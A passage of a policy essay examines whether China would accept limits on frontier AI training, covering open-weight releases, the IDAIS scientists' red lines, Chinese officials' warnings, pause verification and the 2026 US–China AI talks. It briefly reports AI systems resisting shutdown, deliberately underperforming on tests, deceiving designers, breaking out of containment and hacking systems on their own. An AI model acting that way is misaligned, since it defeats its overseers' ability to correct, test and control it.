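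For about 18 months Beijing took no visible action in response. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how open releases spread and how even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some of its best models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness".

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against treating that line as a final decision, because Xi immediately called for security and controllability as well. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. It could stop companies from publishing weights at any time, so it must have considered the risks of the models released so far acceptable.

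Webster also considers fear of dissent, the mechanism behind Mowshowitz's prediction, an unlikely trigger for a crackdown. Dissidents with an open model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check identities and monitor posts. Developers also train some political restrictions into the models' weights, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A model that could help attackers hack Chinese targets seems a more plausible trigger.

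Events in the second half of 2026 partly support both of them:

- **Early July:** The Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to national security and to worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking.
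- **July 27:** Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 anyway, as Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.
- **October 16:** Two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, China would ban the export of 14 and require a license for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).
- **October 22:** An account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that the proposed controls would not cover foreign customers who use Chinese models online.

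Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open AI models, though it isn't doing so. Fedasiuk, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026), expects Beijing to go further and thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download.

Mowshowitz was right that the Chinese government would want a say over open releases, but it took much longer than his argument implied. Its reported concerns were foreign access and national security more than control over Chinese users. The restrictions are still a proposal, and two of the best-known open developers already have their registrations.

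Even strict controls would not show that Beijing is willing to slow down. A government may keep its best models at home simply because it sees them as too valuable to share, and it can go on training better ones. But the controls would help two governments enforce limits in a future agreement if neither country's companies released the weights of their strongest models. As Mowshowitz argued in 2023, almost nobody can control a model once its weights are public.

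A harder test may come soon. In June, Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will respond as Washington did to Mythos, by effectively requiring government approval before release. If Beijing held back such a model because of what it could do, rather than what it might say, Mowshowitz would have much better evidence of China's willingness to restrain AI than the chatbot rules provide.

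## Chinese warnings about AI risk, and whether they lead to agreement

China's domestic rules leave open whether Beijing would accept limits on training powerful models. Mowshowitz's third reply to the China objection is that Washington should ask what China would agree to before assuming that it would refuse. Prominent Chinese scientists and some officials say they share their Western counterparts' fears. His shorthand for this reply is "Pick Up the Phone", a recurring heading in his news roundups. *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, lists US–China negotiations first among its topics.

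Labenz makes a similar case. Many American arguments about AI policy end with the assumption that China will refuse to cooperate, which he calls the "but China" endpoint. He spent two and a half hours on Cognitive Revolution trying to refute it.

### Four meetings of scientists

Many of the most detailed warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements since 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The organizers describe all four meetings in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

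The first took place on October 31, 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted governments to monitor large data centers, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

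The Beijing meeting, on March 10 and 11, 2024, spelled those lines out. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the statement alongside Bengio and Yao. So did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
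- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

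The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

These proposals fall short of a pause, but a government that enforced them would probably have to stop some training runs. The cyberattack line, for example, forbids a capability, so a company could not build a model that has it and promise to use it carefully. The first line is looser because it lets a system improve itself as long as humans approve and help.

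On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organizers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release doesn't name the officials or say that they promised anything.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt more with how to make an agreement work. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for countries to prepare jointly for emergencies and for more research into verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Under its proposals, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and an international body could eventually set standards for checking how countries enforced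 this.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists issued a statement saying that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They asked for mandatory safety testing, red lines that countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Hinton, Yao and Russell attended, as did Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The group again presented its statement to senior Chinese officials.

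The meetings are good evidence that eminent Chinese researchers take existential risk seriously. Two of the four took place in China, with Chinese institutes as partners, which would have been difficult if the government objected to the message. But signing has not led the companies involved, Chinese or American, to slow down. Tang Jie, who predicted that China would soon match Mythos, signed the Venice statement as Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed it too.

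### What Chinese officials have said

In February 2025 China founded its own AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan, who have all signed IDAIS statements. Soon afterward, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. CnAISDA gives people with these views an official platform, but it is not a regulator like the CAC.

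MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it had good reason to choose the most encouraging ones. They include:

- **July 2023:** Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments."
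- **January 2025:** Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.
- **July 2026:** President Xi, in the Shanghai speech in which he also encouraged open source, called for measures "to forestall loss of control."
- **September 2026:** TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI was showing signs of "recursive self-improvement" and might develop faster than humans could foresee or control.

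The TC260 document is probably the most informative, because it goes into more technical detail than a diplomatic speech needs. It lists deception and disobedience as risks of AI models, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke out of containment. The scientists raised much the same concerns in Shanghai a year earlier.

These officials asked for international rules, mostly through the United Nations, and for better monitoring. None of them offered to stop or slow the training of Chinese models. Zeng went further by signing the March 2023 pause letter, but he signed as a scientist.

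### Reasons to discount the warnings

Skeptics have long said that the scientists do not speak for Beijing. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein attacked people who had read a Chinese AI guideline as a sign that Beijing might join a disarmament treaty. Lao Mein called the guideline a public relations statement of the kind Beijing publishes after any international event, and said that nobody in China was talking about it and that people there were instead discussing how much worse Baidu's language model was than ChatGPT.

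*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the best answer to this, arguing that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that leading thinkers' ideas help to frame it. That seems right, and it fits the change since 2023, when it would have been hard to find Xi or a standards body discussing loss of control. But shaping how officials describe a problem takes much less influence than getting the country to stop training its best models, as the fate of the CAC's 2023 draft suggests.

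Warnings also require little of a government. Calling for global rules makes it look responsible to other countries, and as long as Washington rejects such rules, Beijing never has to say what it would give up. Talk of safety can hide suspicion, too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

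A country that is behind may also want a pause for selfish reasons. If two countries agree to train nothing more powerful than the best existing model, the leader has to stop at once, but the other can keep going until it catches up. With a lag of four to seven months, China could catch up to America within a year without breaking the agreement.

This is a serious drawback, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the China objection. If a pause would help China catch up, China has a reason to accept one, so critics can't also assume it would refuse. They would have to argue that China would agree, catch up, and then cheat or withdraw. Negotiators could preserve more of the American lead by limiting how much compute each side uses, but that would give Beijing more reason to see the deal as containment.

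Commenters on Mowshowitz's June 2024 post about Aschenbrenner argued over the same issue. Some said a reckless race was avoidable, while others doubted that China would back down. Both sides had little evidence, because the US and Chinese governments had held only one round of official AI talks by then, in Geneva the month before.

### How quickly someone would have to catch a cheat

Suppose America leads by four months and both countries accept a ceiling at the level of today's best model. Chinese labs reach the ceiling after four months at full speed. They carry on in secret at half speed, since they have nobody left to copy. If America takes six months to notice, China ends up three months ahead. If America notices in two months, China is one month ahead, and American labs can resume with far more chips.

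Verification therefore has to be fast, though not perfect. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2023 that outsiders can notice large training runs. The registration system in the Beijing statement would make this easier, because inspectors could compare a country's declared runs with its chips and electricity use.

Developers could still hide a training run. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, so inspectors who count chips only inside China would miss some of it. Better methods may also let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, so a threshold that covers every worrying run today may miss some in two years.

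Beijing would have the same problem with American companies, which keep some of their strongest models internal. A Chinese negotiator has no obvious way to tell whether OpenAI has stopped training or only stopped announcing new models. An agreement that satisfied Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors, or a third party both sides trust, see inside American data centers.

All this favors starting early, as Mowshowitz and the Venice signatories want. Governments could test inspection methods on a few data centers while little depends on the results. Inventing those methods in the weeks after a disaster would be much harder. The work would also help people who expect China to cheat, since they need to be able to detect cheating.

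### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

Before 2026 the two governments had agreed on very little. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but the official AI safety talks that had begun in Geneva lapsed for about two years.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials thought the talks could benefit Washington whatever China's motives were, by giving it insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

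Few people expected the talks to slow AI development. In mid-September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Bessent had already ruled out an American pause. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue later that month during trade consultations in the United States. Thorbecke had urged the governments to keep the safety talks separate from their economic contest.

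Before Trump and Xi met in Washington, American officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). During Xi's state visit, from September 23 to 25, the two sides agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese announcement). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI.

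So the governments did make contact, and China responded. That counts against the strongest version of the objection, that talking to Beijing about AI safety is pointless. It is little evidence about whether they would agree to a pause, because the published terms cover risks, benefits and incidents but don't mention limits on training. Trump had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

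### An alert channel without rules

A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the two sides don't trust each other. If an American model broke into Chinese computer systems on its own, as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent that mistake.

But a channel works only if both sides know when to use it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the same state-affiliated account that had warned of containment, set out what the November talks should settle: a common definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what would happen if a country failed to report one. The account was more optimistic about cooperation than it had been months earlier and wanted more countries to have a say, but it did not propose limits on development.

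As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A week earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods would be a step toward verification, since a limit on dangerous capabilities requires both countries to measure them the same way. The dialogue still included no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

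It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and there seems to have been no public report of a meeting or its results by early December. Abiri thought the talks should next address what developers have to do before releasing a system.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

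Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In public, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation and human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The leaders did agree on one limit. Bessent said afterwards that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armies use AI, so a country can honor it while training the most powerful models it can.

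The promise would also be very hard to check. An inspector can look for a huge data center, but can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. The two governments were apparently willing to accept a promise they can't verify when keeping it means giving up little. Both would have to give up a great deal to pause training, so they would probably insist on much better evidence.

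Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the meeting.

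Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt in training, so the record of 2026 doesn't support treating a Chinese refusal as a known fact, as the objection does. It doesn't support a confident prediction that China would accept either, since Beijing could have embarrassed Washington by proposing a halt itself. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
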